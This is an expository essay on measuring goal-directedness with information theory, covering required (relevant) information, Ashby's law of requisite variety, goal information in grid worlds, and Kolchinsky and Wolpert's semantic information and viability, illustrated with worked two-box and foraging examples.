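# Can the information a goal requires measure how goal-directed a system is?

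## What a grade of goal-directedness has to do

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is directed at bringing about some outcome. Biologists, engineers and philosophers apply the idea to systems as different as a bacterium that swims towards food, a thermostat that holds a room at twenty degrees, and a bird that hides seeds in autumn and digs them up in winter. They usually contrast these with a stone lying in a field. It seems natural to rank the bird above the bacterium and the bacterium above the stone, though the thermostat is harder to place. This ranking suggests that all four belong on a single scale.

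Philosophers have mostly looked for necessary and sufficient conditions for a system to count as goal-directed. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, report that this search has produced no consensus, and they postpone it in favour of measurement. They think that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components. Persistence is, roughly, a system's tendency to get back on course after a disturbance, and plasticity is its tendency to reach the same end from different starting points. If they are right, a single number may not be enough, since a system could be high on one component and low on the other. Anyone who proposes a single scale has to show that it does not leave out something important.

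One possible scale comes from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s.

### A world with two boxes

In a simple example, the world consists of two boxes, left and right, and a fair coin toss determines which one holds food. The system opens one box, which ends the round. The state of the world is the food's location, and the system's action is the box it opens. The reward is 1 if that box holds food and 0 otherwise.

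A policy is the rule, possibly random, that a system uses to pick an action in each state of the world. In *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, Tishby and Polani write it as π(a|s), the probability of action a when the state is s. Unlike in the two-box example, actions in their setting also change the state, and rewards add up over many steps, but the definition is the same.

A system that can smell food through the lid opens the right box every time and earns an average reward of 1. A system that always opens the left box earns ½, as does one that chooses by tossing a coin. Both follow blind policies: their actions do not depend on the state of the world. A system with a poor sense of smell could fall in between, opening the box with the food four times in five, whichever box that is, and earning ⅘.

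### Three quantities in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain something is before anyone has looked. For a quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the base-two logarithm makes the unit the bit. The location of the food has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. If the coin were biased, so that the food lay on the left three times in four, the entropy would fall to about 0.81 bits, and if the food were always on the left it would be zero.

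Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty goes away when one learns something else. For the state S and the action A it is

I(S;A) = H(S) − H(S|A),

where H(S|A) is the uncertainty about the state that remains for someone who knows the action. Watching which box the system with the perfect nose opens tells an onlooker exactly where the food was, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Watching a blind system tells the onlooker nothing, and the figure is 0. With the poor nose, the onlooker is left with odds of four to one, which amount to 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is about 0.28 bits. (The last fifth of accuracy is dear. Going from half right to four-fifths right takes 0.28 bits, and going from there to always right takes another 0.72.) The mutual information between world states and actions, under the policy a system actually follows, is its used information.

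The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions over the same possibilities. If p describes what really happens and q what somebody expects, it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)],

the average number of extra bits that person spends on describing events because of the wrong expectation. Suppose the food is on the left and an observer expects the system with the poor nose to open either box with equal chance. The real odds are 0.8 to 0.2, and the divergence is 0.8 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.4, again about 0.28 bits. The agreement with the previous figure is no coincidence: mutual information is the average divergence between what a system does in a particular state and what it does overall. The divergence is not symmetric, however. Swap p and q and the result is 0.32. It can also be infinite, as it is for an observer who was certain that the system never errs and then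 has to account for a mistake.

### The proposal

The proposal is that a system is more goal-directed the more it must find out about the world to reach an outcome. In the two-box example, getting the food every time takes 1 bit. With four boxes it would take 2 bits, and with food in both of the original boxes it would take none, since any action would succeed and there would be nothing to direct. Counting the bits a system uses is not enough, because a system that reliably opens the empty box uses a full bit and never gets the food. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, describe a similar case in biology, a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims away from it. The proposal therefore fixes an outcome first and then measures the required information, which is the least information used by any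 policy that reaches a stated level of success. Kolchinsky and Wolpert fix survival as the outcome and similarly suggest grading a system's autonomous agency by the amount of information it has that its survival depends on.

### Four reasonable demands

Whether this is a good grade depends on what a grade should do. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) grade a system by how well a goal predicts its actions. They wanted the grade to stay the same when the units of the goal change, to be lowest when the system acts at random, and to be zero when the system has no influence on the goal. Comparing quite different measures, including ones that grade by results alone, requires a slightly broader list. The four criteria below seem reasonable, but a measure that fails one of them may still be useful.

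A grade should describe the system and not only its surroundings. Suppose that the food is always in the left box. A system that sniffs at the lids and a system that always opens the left box will both find the food, but they would behave differently if somebody moved it, and that difference seems to be a good part of what people mean by pursuing a goal. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) contains a similar argument that observed behaviour is a poor guide to agency, because external conditions can stop a system from doing what it otherwise could, and a brain does not lose its capacity for agency when the body cannot carry out its commands. Kolchinsky and Wolpert have a related worry that when an economist or a statistician assigns a goal from outside and counts the information that serves it, the information has meaning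 for the scientist and not necessarily for the system. The surroundings still matter, since the bird's memories are of a forest, but two different systems in the same surroundings should be able to receive different grades.

Inert things should score low, but this is hard to arrange because a goal is so easy to make up. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that one can view a rock as having the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. The rock always achieves the second goal, so success cannot be what gives rocks a low score. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use a thought experiment that works better. Rocks swapped between fields crumble no faster over the next year than before, whereas more food-caching birds die within the year if they are moved to forests where they have hidden nothing. By this test a hurricane scores low too, since over an hour it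 does about as well above one stretch of warm ocean as above another, although it is not inert in the everyday sense. The thermostat is a borderline case. A modern one can predict where the temperature is heading, and *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* treats it as a warning against defining agency by behavioural capacity alone. It would be a mistake to decide in advance whether a thermostat should score close to a rock or close to a bacterium.

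A grade should also separate pursuing a goal from reaching it by luck. A blind system finds the food half the time in a single round, but it would succeed ten times in a row only about once in a thousand runs. The conditions also have to vary between rounds, because a system that always opens the left box will succeed for as long as the food stays there. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, takes flexibility as a mark of goal-directed agents, which reach the goal from many initial conditions and can usually get round obstacles.

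A grade of goal-directedness must also account for systems that pursue a goal and miss it. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, describe a patient with damage to the cerebellum who tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth. His hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. The movement fails, but it is still directed at a goal. A plain success rate would grade this patient too low, just as it would grade a system that succeeds by luck too high. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, want any measure to distinguish being directed towards a goal from being able to reach it. Their limiting case is a "cheese-craving stone" that takes the place of a mouse in a maze. The stone cannot move, so its best possible behaviour is the same as its random behaviour.

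Finally, the ordering should not change when we describe the same situation differently. It should not depend on which box we call "left" or whether we measure the reward in grams or calories. Adding irrelevant detail should not affect it either. Suppose we record the weather along with the position of the food, and rain is as likely as not. There are now four equally likely states instead of two, and the entropy of the state doubles to 2 bits, so a grade based on entropy would fail this test. A grade based on mutual information would pass if the system ignores the weather, because the mutual information between state and action would stay the same.

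Some redescriptions of a goal are not clearly harmless. The mouse's goal could be described as getting this piece of cheese, getting any cheese or ending its hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard distinguish between winning a tennis match, winning it by some margin and winning it in under a certain number of minutes. A player who wins quickly satisfies all the tennis descriptions, but winning quickly may well require more information than just winning. I would not expect all these descriptions to get the same grade, so somebody has to choose one. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* concludes more generally that any verdict on whether a system is an agent depends on choices of this kind.

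### Signals from the goal

The wish to rank systems by purpose without first settling whether they have minds goes back to the 1943 essay. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived. He also describes the essay as central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

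Rosenblueth and colleagues looked only at what goes into an object and what comes out. They called behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo has such a condition, but a roulette wheel does not, and neither does a clock, however orderly its movement. The mechanism behind purpose is negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal is used to correct the action. They held that all purposeful behaviour needs some "signals from the goal" at some time. A frog snapping at a fly moves too fast to use such signals once the strike has begun, so it has to rely on what it saw before.

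They also ordered behaviour by how much prediction it takes. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to, while a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires forecasting the paths of both the target and the stone. This ordering has no unit, and the three men admitted that their dichotomies were arbitrary and that the phrase "may be interpreted" was vague. The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised the essay, and Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, found little in it that he had not objected to.

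Feedback explains why a goal-seeking system needs signals. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby explained how much signal it needs with his law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He described the law as a game in which a disturbance D picks a row of a table, a regulator R sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome E. Ashby wrote, "Only variety in R can force down the variety due to D". For example, if no outcome occurs twice in the same column, a regulator with three moves cannot reduce nine disturbances to fewer than three outcomes.

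The version with entropies comes closest to the modern proposal. Assume that, for a fixed move by the regulator, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance, so that H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R). Then

H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E).

The equality holds because each side is the joint entropy of D and R, and the last step because learning R cannot, on average, make E more uncertain. Rearranged, this gives

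H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)],

and the bracket is just the mutual information between disturbance and response. In the two-box world the disturbance is the position of the food, the response is the choice of box, and the outcome is a meal or no meal. A system that eats every time has an outcome with zero entropy, so its choices must carry at least 1 bit about the food. The system with the poor nose uses 0.28 bits, and the law leaves it with at least 0.72 bits of uncertainty about its next meal, which is exactly what odds of four to one amount to. The law is a piece of arithmetic about tables, and as Ashby noted it owes nothing to experiment.

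A constant outcome does not by itself identify a goal, since a system that goes hungry every time also has one. Ashby also saw that the table, which gives the outcome for each pair of disturbance and response, sometimes absorbs part of the disturbance without any help from the regulator. The minimum information the regulator needs then drops by that amount. For example, a thermostat needs less information to hold the temperature steady in a house with thick walls than in a tent.

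## The fewest bits a task requires

Ashby's law sets a minimum on the information a regulator needs to keep its outcomes within a given spread. To measure what a goal demands, one can replace the spread of outcomes with a level of success. Salge and Polani (2014), in *Don't Believe Everything You Hear; Preserving Relevant Information by Discarding Social Information*, give a compact definition. Let p(s) be the probability of state s, and let U(s,a) be the reward for taking action a in that state. Every policy π then has an expected reward E[U], which is the average of U(s,a) over the states and the actions it picks in them. The required information at level u, which the literature calls relevant information, is then

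RI(u) = min I(S;A) over all policies π with E[U] ≥ u.

The formula contains the odds, the rewards and the level u but no term for any particular system, which leads to the main objection to using it to grade systems.

An earlier version of the measure did not take a minimum and assumed that a system chooses evenly among the best actions. Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues (2006) explain in *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies* why this overstates the information a task requires. Suppose food is equally likely to be in the left box only or in both boxes. A system that tosses a coin to choose when both boxes hold food uses about 0.31 bits, because its choice depends on which case it is in. A system that always opens the left box eats just as often and uses no information about where the food is.

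The information a task requires also differs from the amount a system has. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (2026) has an example with four equally likely states, each labelled with two binary digits, where the task is to report the first digit. The first digit can stand for the position of the food and the second for the weather. A system that recognises the exact state when it rains, but otherwise notices only that it is dry, has 1.5 bits about the world on average. It still has to guess where the food is in dry weather, which is half the time. A system that smells where the food is and ignores the weather has only 1 bit, but it always reports the position correctly.

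Mutual information is symmetric, so the actions of a system that earns u must also reveal at least RI(u) bits about the world. Salge and Polani used this in a simulation where ten agents look for treasure in ten places. One agent could watch the choices of the others, which knew only some of the places where the treasure was not. It went to the right place in about 30% of its turns, compared with 18% for the others.

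### The curve for two boxes

In the two-box world with equal odds, Ashby's inequality gives the answer almost at once. The position of the food has an entropy of 1 bit. If the system eats with probability q, the outcome has an entropy of

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q),

so the choice of box must carry at least 1 − H(q) bits about the food. A system that opens the box with the food with probability q, whichever box that is, uses exactly this amount. For success rates of one half and above, therefore, RI(q) = 1 − H(q). Perfect success takes 1 bit. For 90% success the entropy H(0.9), which is the same as H(0.1), is about 0.47, and the system needs about 0.53 bits.

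Plotted against the number of bits used, the highest possible success rate starts at 50% with no bits and rises steeply at first, then more slowly. Reaching 60% takes only 0.03 bits and 70% takes 0.12, but 99% takes 0.92, and going from there to 100% takes another 0.08. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, a study of mice that turn a wheel to report whether a pattern appeared on the left or the right, uses a curve of the same kind. No policy can lie above the curve, and a policy below it succeeds less often than its bits allow. The system with the poor nose lies exactly on the curve. A system that always notices food on the left but picks a side at random when the food is on the right lies below it, because it eats three times in four and uses 0.31 bits when 0.19 would be enough.

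The curve starts at the success rate of the best blind policy. If the food is on the left 75% of the time, a system that always opens the left box succeeds 75% of the time without any information. Succeeding 90% of the time then requires 0.34 bits, and succeeding every time requires 0.81.

There is an equivalent way to define the curve that makes it easier to compute. Instead of fixing u, one picks a number β, zero or larger, and looks for the policy that minimises

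I(S;A) − β E[U].

The multiplier β is a price, namely the number of bits one would pay for one more unit of expected reward. Each β picks out the point on the curve where extra reward costs exactly that much. With two equally likely boxes, the best policy opens the box with the food with probability 2^β/(1 + 2^β). This is a coin toss at β = 0, the poor nose at β = 2 and 90% success at β ≈ 3.2, and it approaches certainty as β grows. (Conventions differ. In *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), β multiplies the information instead, so a large β there means thrift.)

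Accepting a slightly worse result can greatly reduce the information a task requires. Polani and colleagues imagine a quiz show where one door hides 100,000 units and the other 99,999. Always picking the better door still takes 1 bit, but a contestant who is willing to lose half a unit on average needs no information.

### Computing the minimum

For a single decision there is a standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It comes from rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with how far one can compress a message when some errors are acceptable. Begin with a guess at p(a), the overall frequency of each action. For that guess the best policy is

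π(a|s) = p(a) 2^(βU(s,a)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) just makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy implies new overall frequencies, p(a) = Σ p(s) π(a|s). Put these back into the formula, and repeat until nothing changes.

In the world where the food is on the left three times in four, with β = 2, the calculation can start from the guess that the system opens both boxes equally often. The formula then gives a policy that finds the food 80% of the time, whichever box it is in, and opens the left box 65% of the time overall. Using 65% as the new guess raises the left-box rate to 74%, then 79%, and it settles at about 92%. The final policy opens the left box 98% of the time when the food is there and 73% of the time when it is not. It still finds the food 80% of the time, but it uses 0.09 bits where the first policy used 0.21, because it makes the usual action a habit. Liu and Gershman (2025),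 in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, use the same formula to model human choice and point out that at low β it predicts that people repeat their common actions regardless of the situation.

When a task takes many steps, the worth of an action depends on what the system does afterwards, so U is no longer a fixed table. The solution of Polani and colleagues is to alternate between two calculations. Given a policy, they first compute the value V(s) of each state, the total reward the system can expect from there on. It satisfies

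V(s) = Σ π(a|s) p(s'|s,a) [r(s,a,s') + V(s')],

where the sum runs over actions a and next states s', and r is the immediate reward. Starting from any guess for V, one puts it into the right-hand side, gets a better V on the left, and goes round again; this is value iteration. The expression in brackets, averaged over next states only, then gives U(s,a), the worth of each action. The second calculation takes this U as fixed and finds the policy with the best trade-off at the chosen β, as in the single-decision case. That policy changes the values, so the whole procedure starts again and continues until policy and values agree.

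Van Dijk's *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour* (2013) describes a version that starts with a uniform policy and all utilities at zero, then updates each quantity once per round. Nobody had proved that these alternating updates always converge, but Van Dijk found that they did in practice, as did Polani and colleagues.

As a case study, Polani and colleagues use a colony of identical cells that must grow to 100 cells before it can produce spores. At each step, the colony stakes some of its cells on producing progeny. The staked cells double in number with probability 0.4 and otherwise all die. The colony also loses a proportion δ of its other cells at each step. The state is the colony's size, the action is the number of cells it stakes, and success means reaching 100 cells.

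With no decay (δ = 0), the best strategy succeeds about 40% of the time, averaged over all starting sizes, and takes 3.70 bits per decision. At δ = 0.1 it succeeds 35% of the time and takes 5.36 bits. At δ = 0.5 it succeeds 28% of the time and takes 4.84 bits, so the number of bits does not simply rise with the difficulty of the task. More importantly, a slightly worse strategy can require much less information. At δ = 0.5, going from 28% success to 27% cuts the required information from 4.84 bits to 1.73, and with almost no information the colony still succeeds 20% of the time. Anyone who quotes a figure for required information therefore has to state the success rate too.

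### From one decision to a whole route

Van Dijk also applies the method to an agent that moves north, south, east or west on an open grid of 7 by 14 cells until it reaches a goal cell. Optimal behaviour requires 0.35 bits per step if the goal is in a corner and 1.19 bits if it is in the centre. Walls account for much of the difference. An agent whose goal is the north-west corner can choose randomly between north and west, because the walls stop it from overshooting. If the goal is the centre, the agent needs information about which side of the centre it is on. With practically no information, the agent's expected reward, which is discounted for later arrival, is 0.67 for the corner and 0.13 for the centre.

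These figures are averages for one step. Tishby and Polani extend the count to everything that follows. They call their quantity information-to-go, by analogy with the reward still to come. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual distribution of all future states and actions, given the present state s and action a, and a much simpler expectation in which the steps have nothing to do with each other. In this expectation every state is equally likely, with probability p̂(s), and every action has its average frequency under the policy, π̂(a). The divergence splits into one contribution per step:

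J(s,a) = E[ log₂ p(s'|s,a)/p̂(s') + log₂ π(a'|s')/π̂(a') + J(s',a') ],

where s' and a' are the next state and action. This equation has the same recursive form as the one for V, so an alternating method again finds the policy that minimises J minus β times the future reward.

Tishby and Polani try the method on a maze in which every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the target. At low β, the agent wanders almost at random. As β rises, its movements get more precise and its routes shorter. Even when β is so large that only reward matters, the method selects the policy with the lowest information-to-go among those with the shortest route.

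Information-to-go, however, differs slightly from the information a long task requires. The second term in the brackets measures the information the agent uses to decide, but the first measures the environment's response, which Tishby and Polani include deliberately because they are interested in agent and environment together. In a maze of 64 cells where each move has only one possible result, this first term is log₂ 64 = 6 bits at every step, whatever the agent decides. *A space of goals* (Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues, 2021) notes that the term favours short routes for being short, and that information-to-go leaves out the first decision because it takes the first action as given. The paper's own measure, Decision Information, keeps only the decision terms, includes the first decision, and weights each state by how often the agent visits it on the way to the goal. On a 5-by-5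 grid, going from a corner to the centre takes 5.42 bits by this measure and going from the centre to that corner takes 1.42, although both routes are four steps long.

All these calculations assume that the agent could in principle sense the full state of the world. Fox and Tishby (2015), in *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents*, drop this assumption and minimise the information between the agent's latest observation and its action. The problem is then no longer convex, so a search can get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best, and they knew of no efficient method that avoids this. For most real organisms, the exact minimum may therefore be impractical to compute even when it is clearly defined.

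### Information about the goal itself

So far the goal has stayed the same throughout. Many animals switch between goals, and then they need to keep track of which one they are pursuing as well as of the world. Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What do You Want to do Today?*, represent the current goal by a random variable G and let the policy depend on both state and goal. They measure the goal information in an agent's behaviour as

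I(G;A|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|S,G),

which is how much the goal tells someone about the action when that person already knows the state.

The two-box world shows why the state has to appear in the formula. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the system is hungry and wants the box with the food, or full and wants the empty box for storage. If it always succeeds, it opens each box half the time wherever the food is, so the plain mutual information I(S;A) is zero. An onlooker who didn't know about the two goals would think the system was blind. But someone who knows where the food is can infer the goal from the action, so I(G;A|S) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the goal can likewise infer where the food is, which is also 1 bit.

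The main experiment uses a grid world of six rooms connected by doorways. The goal is equally likely to be any free cell, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching it, with later rewards counting for less. The required goal information is the smallest I(G;A|S) that allows a given expected reward, and the same alternating algorithm finds it. Van Dijk and colleagues found that an agent could get close to 90% of the best performance with about half the goal information that the best performance requires. The curve for goal information has the same general shape as the one for sensory information.

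The amount of goal information needed also varies by location. The agent needs more in the middle of the world, where the goal could lie in any direction, and less beside the walls and in the doorways. The amount peaks in front of the doorways, especially where routes to several of them cross and the agent must commit to one. In his later thesis, which uses a larger grid, van Dijk calculates that identifying the goal cell takes 9.4 bits, but an optimal agent uses an average of only 1.06 bits per step. It does not have to consider the exact cell while it is still on its way to the right room.

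Goal information alone would be a poor measure of how goal-directed a system is. A moth that only ever flies towards lamps has none, however persistently it flies, because its goal never varies. The quantity measures versatility among goals, without testing whether the agent pursues them. Van Dijk and colleagues also point out that an agent that uses as little goal information as possible reveals as little as possible about its goal to anyone watching. Such an agent might therefore look less purposeful than it is.

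### Why the curve might be a grade

The curve describes how much information a task requires. The best argument for also using it to grade goal-directedness starts from the fact that sensing takes a lot of energy. Van Dijk and colleagues report that the retina accounts for 10% of a resting blowfly's energy consumption, and the brain for 20% of a human's. An animal that takes in more information than it needs wastes energy that a competitor could use for something else. They assume that organisms take in and process no more information than necessary, which they call the information parsimony hypothesis. Tishby and Polani propose something similar, and add that organisms should accept slightly worse behaviour when it requires far fewer bits.

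If the hypothesis is true, an organism should use about as much information as its actual level of success requires. On the sloping part of the curve, any policy with fewer bits achieves less, so it seems fair to say that the organism uses those bits for its goal. A stone would score zero, as would an animal that reaches its food by always doing the same thing. A higher score would mean that more of the organism's behavior depends on the state of the world in a way that serves its goal.

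Van Dijk's thesis discusses two objections to the parsimony hypothesis. The first is that the brain contains a great deal of redundancy, contrary to an early prediction by the neuroscientist Horace Barlow. Van Dijk replies that the hypothesis is about discarding unimportant information, and that if the brain makes many copies of what it keeps, keeping useless information wastes even more resources. The second objection is that some senses work close to the limits of physics. Rods in a toad's retina, for example, can respond to a single photon. Van Dijk replies that blind cavefish and other animals have lost senses they no longer needed. I find the first reply convincing. The second shows that selection can remove a useless sense, but it doesn't show that a typical animal is near the minimum information it needs.

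Measurements of bacteria also leave parsimony untested. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* reports that the bacterium *E. coli*, when it swims up a chemical gradient, encodes far less information than the arriving molecules would physically allow, and attributes this to constraints inside the cell. A test of parsimony would compare the information the bacterium encodes with the minimum it needs to climb the gradient as fast as it does.

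The evidence from people is more direct. Liu and Gershman, who call I(S;A) policy complexity, report that most participants in earlier experiments used less of it than the highest reward required, because complex policies take memory and time. In their own experiment, people adjusted both the number of actions they considered and the complexity of their policy, and stayed close to the best achievable reward. Experimenters can estimate policy complexity from behaviour alone, as *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (2024) does from the stimuli each person saw and the keys they pressed. However, these are short laboratory tasks in which the experimenter sets the reward. It is much harder to place a wild animal on a curve of reward against information when nobody has specified its goal.

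Most researchers who work with these quantities do not use them to grade how goal-directed a system is. Polani and colleagues, Tishby and Polani, and Salge and Polani ask how much information is needed to achieve a given reward. Van Dijk and colleagues discuss goal-directed behaviour, but they assume that the agent has a goal and do not rank agents by how strongly they pursue it. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, reject one version of such a grade. They prove that success in a simple regulation task with binary signals requires a positive amount of information, provided that the challenges are unpredictable, call for different responses and have no other causal route to the output. But they also construct controllers with identical information profiles and opposite results, and conclude that causal coupling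 alone does not measure agency. Like the system that reliably opens the empty box, these controllers are stronger evidence against grading systems by the information they use than against grading them by the information their goal requires. MacDermott and colleagues do grade goal-directedness, but by prediction. Kolchinsky and Wolpert, who base their grade on survival, come closest to the full proposal.

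## The bits a system needs to survive, as a degree of agency

To work out a task's required information, someone must first decide what counts as success. In a laboratory the experimenter decides, but for a bacterium in a pond it is not obvious who should. Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted a measure that would apply to any physical system, even a sample from an alien planet, so they looked for a goal that a system has without anyone assigning it.

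Biologists often take evolutionary success to be the goal of an organism. According to teleosemantics, a trait carries meaning if natural selection favoured it because it correlated with some state of the world. For example, a frog snaps at small black spots because in its ancestors' time such spots were mostly flies. Kolchinsky and Wolpert have two objections to using this approach as their foundation. It leaves out everything that did not evolve, such as a designed cell. It also depends on the past, so a frog newly assembled in a laboratory would have no meaningful information, even if it matched an ordinary frog atom for atom.

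Kolchinsky and Wolpert turned instead to research on autonomous agents, which are systems far from thermal equilibrium that actively maintain their own existence. Survival is a goal that comes from such a system's own workings. Semantic information is the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for it to continue existing. They suggest grading a system's autonomous agency by how much semantic information it has.

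### Existence as a number

Viability is a number saying how far a system still exists at a given time. They define it as the negative of the entropy of the system's state X at a chosen time τ:

V = −H(X_τ) = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, so V describes a population of possible birds rather than a single bird. While the birds are alive, their atoms occupy only a tiny fraction of their possible arrangements, and V is high. As more birds die and decay, the range of arrangements widens and V falls. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that only about one in 2^46,000,000 possible arrangements of an *E. coli* bacterium's atoms makes a living cell.

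This is why high entropy rules out survival. If a system has N possible states and it can maintain itself in only n of them, the probability that it is in one of those n states is at most about

(log₂ N − H) / (log₂ N − log₂ n).

A system with 2^1000 possible states, 2^100 viable ones and an entropy of 550 bits is alive at most half the time. But low entropy doesn't guarantee survival, because a system could reliably be in the same dead state. It also doesn't guarantee that the system remains the same thing. Humans and rhinoceroses both have low entropy, so a human who turned into a rhinoceros would lose no viability.

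Other definitions are possible. One is the probability of being in a viable state, but nobody can list the viable states of even one bacterium. Another is the distance from thermal equilibrium, but many open systems have no equilibrium to measure from. An example is a Bénard cell, the pattern of circulation that forms in a fluid heated from below.

The scientist therefore still picks the viability function, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit. They give three reasons why this is better than picking a goal. First, a viability function applies to a rock, a city or a galaxy, while a utility function usually fits one scenario. Second, scientists may eventually be able to derive viability from the dynamics of the system and its environment. Third, an agent has to keep existing to pursue almost any goal over time. The third reason matters most for grading goal-directedness, because it might allow survival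 to stand in for goals in general.

### Scrambling what a system knows

Correlation with the environment is easy to come by, so the definition needs a test of which correlations matter. Suppose that the system in the two-box world sniffs at the lids before the round starts, and starves if it opens the empty box. Let X₀ be its state at the start, including whatever the sniff left behind, and let Y₀ be the state of the environment. A full scrambling keeps the odds of each but removes the connection between them:

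p(x₀, y₀) becomes p(x₀) p(y₀).

Nothing else changes. The system still carries the trace of a smell and still acts on it, but the trace now points to the food only half the time. The value of information is the viability that this costs:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(fully scrambled).

The value does not show which bits made the difference. In an example of Kolchinsky and Wolpert, a system knows which of two places holds its food and also has 1,000 bits about matters that do not affect its survival. To separate the 1 bit from the 1,000, they scramble selectively. A coarse-graining φ treats some states of the environment as one, and the system's state then depends only on the merged description:

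p̂(x₀|y₀) = p(x₀|φ(y₀)).

Each coarse-graining preserves some amount of information and leads to some viability at time τ. The information/viability curve gives the highest viability for each amount preserved. The amount of semantic information is the smallest amount that keeps viability at its actual level. The semantic efficiency is this amount divided by all the information the system has about its environment. In the example, the amount of semantic information is 1 bit and the efficiency is 1/1001.

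This curve resembles the curve of reward against information for a task, but required information is a minimum over all possible policies, whereas semantic information is a minimum over blurred versions of the information one particular system has.

So far the information has been present from the start, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the useful part of it stored semantic information. A bacterium that keeps measuring the direction of food acquires its information along the way. For this they define observed semantic information, which replaces mutual information with transfer entropy:

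Σ I(Y_t ; X_{t+1} | X_t), summed over the time steps t.

Each term in the transfer entropy is the information that the environment's present state provides about the system's next state, beyond what the system's present state already provides. Scrambling the transfer entropy means blurring the system's response to the environment at every step while leaving the environment's response to the system unchanged. A system that arrives at the two boxes without knowing which holds the food, and then sniffs to find out, has no stored information about the food but acquires 1 bit of observed information.

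### The rock, the hurricane and the bird

Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine moving rocks, hurricanes and food-caching birds to new surroundings. This thought experiment shows why the degree of agency depends on a difference in viability and not on viability itself. Rocks last a long time, but they change so slowly that their surroundings hardly matter, so their viability is high and their value of information is close to zero.

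A hurricane is much less like a rock than its score suggests, because it would soon die without the energy that flows from the warm ocean to the cold air above. Scrambling only moves each hurricane to surroundings that another hurricane might have had, and in this example those are all in the Caribbean in summer, so the warm ocean is still there. The bird, however, depends on a match between its own memory and its own forest, which scrambling destroys. The bird scores high over a year, but over an hour it would presumably score about as low as the hurricane, since it can easily go that long without food. The score also depends on the boundary and the starting distribution that the scientist picks.

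Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025) build on this contrast in *The Physics of Life*, arguing that using information to stay viable is one of the most distinctive features of living things, and that hurricanes may persist without any semantic information. Kolchinsky, a coauthor, had been more cautious in earlier work with Wolpert, writing that high semantic information is necessary for life but perhaps not sufficient.

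The caution seems justified, because a thing can have stored semantic information without doing anything. By late spring, the snow patches in the sun have melted, and most of those left on a mountain lie in the shade. The positions of the remaining patches therefore carry information about where the shade is. If we scrambled this information by moving each patch to a random place, far more would melt within a month. The value of information is therefore positive, although a snow patch pursues no goal. Observed semantic information avoids this result, since no information that reaches a patch during the month helps it last. It is probably the better measure for grading behaviour.

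### A creature that seeks food and one that flees it

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulate a simple agent. Its world has five places in a row, and food is equally likely to be in any of them. The agent starts in the middle, at place 3, with exact information about where the food is, and moves towards the food at each step. It eats as soon as it is within one place of the food. Its satiation level starts at 5 and drops by one with every step without food, and the agent dies when the level reaches zero.

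The agent has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits about the food. Food at places 2, 3 or 4 is already within reach, so it does not matter which of the three it is. The best coarse-graining merges them and keeps places 1 and 5 separate. The three resulting cases have probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and an entropy of 1.37 bits. At τ = 5, the information/viability curve reaches the agent's actual viability at 1.37 bits, so this is the amount of semantic information. The efficiency is about 0.6.

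An agent designed for this world could survive on less information. It has to go left when the food is at place 1 and right when it is at place 5, and otherwise it can toss a coin. Its direction carries only 0.4 bits about the food's location. Blurring the original agent's knowledge cannot reduce the figure this far, because it does not change how the agent acts on what it knows.

The value of information in the simulation is about 22.1 bits, but most of that comes from how Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat death. They give the dead state an entropy of 100 bits, on the grounds that there are many more ways to be dead than alive, and by the rules of the model a fully scrambled agent should starve in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the runs. If they gave the dead state 50 bits instead, the value of information would fall by nearly half, while the amount of semantic information would stay at 1.37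 bits.

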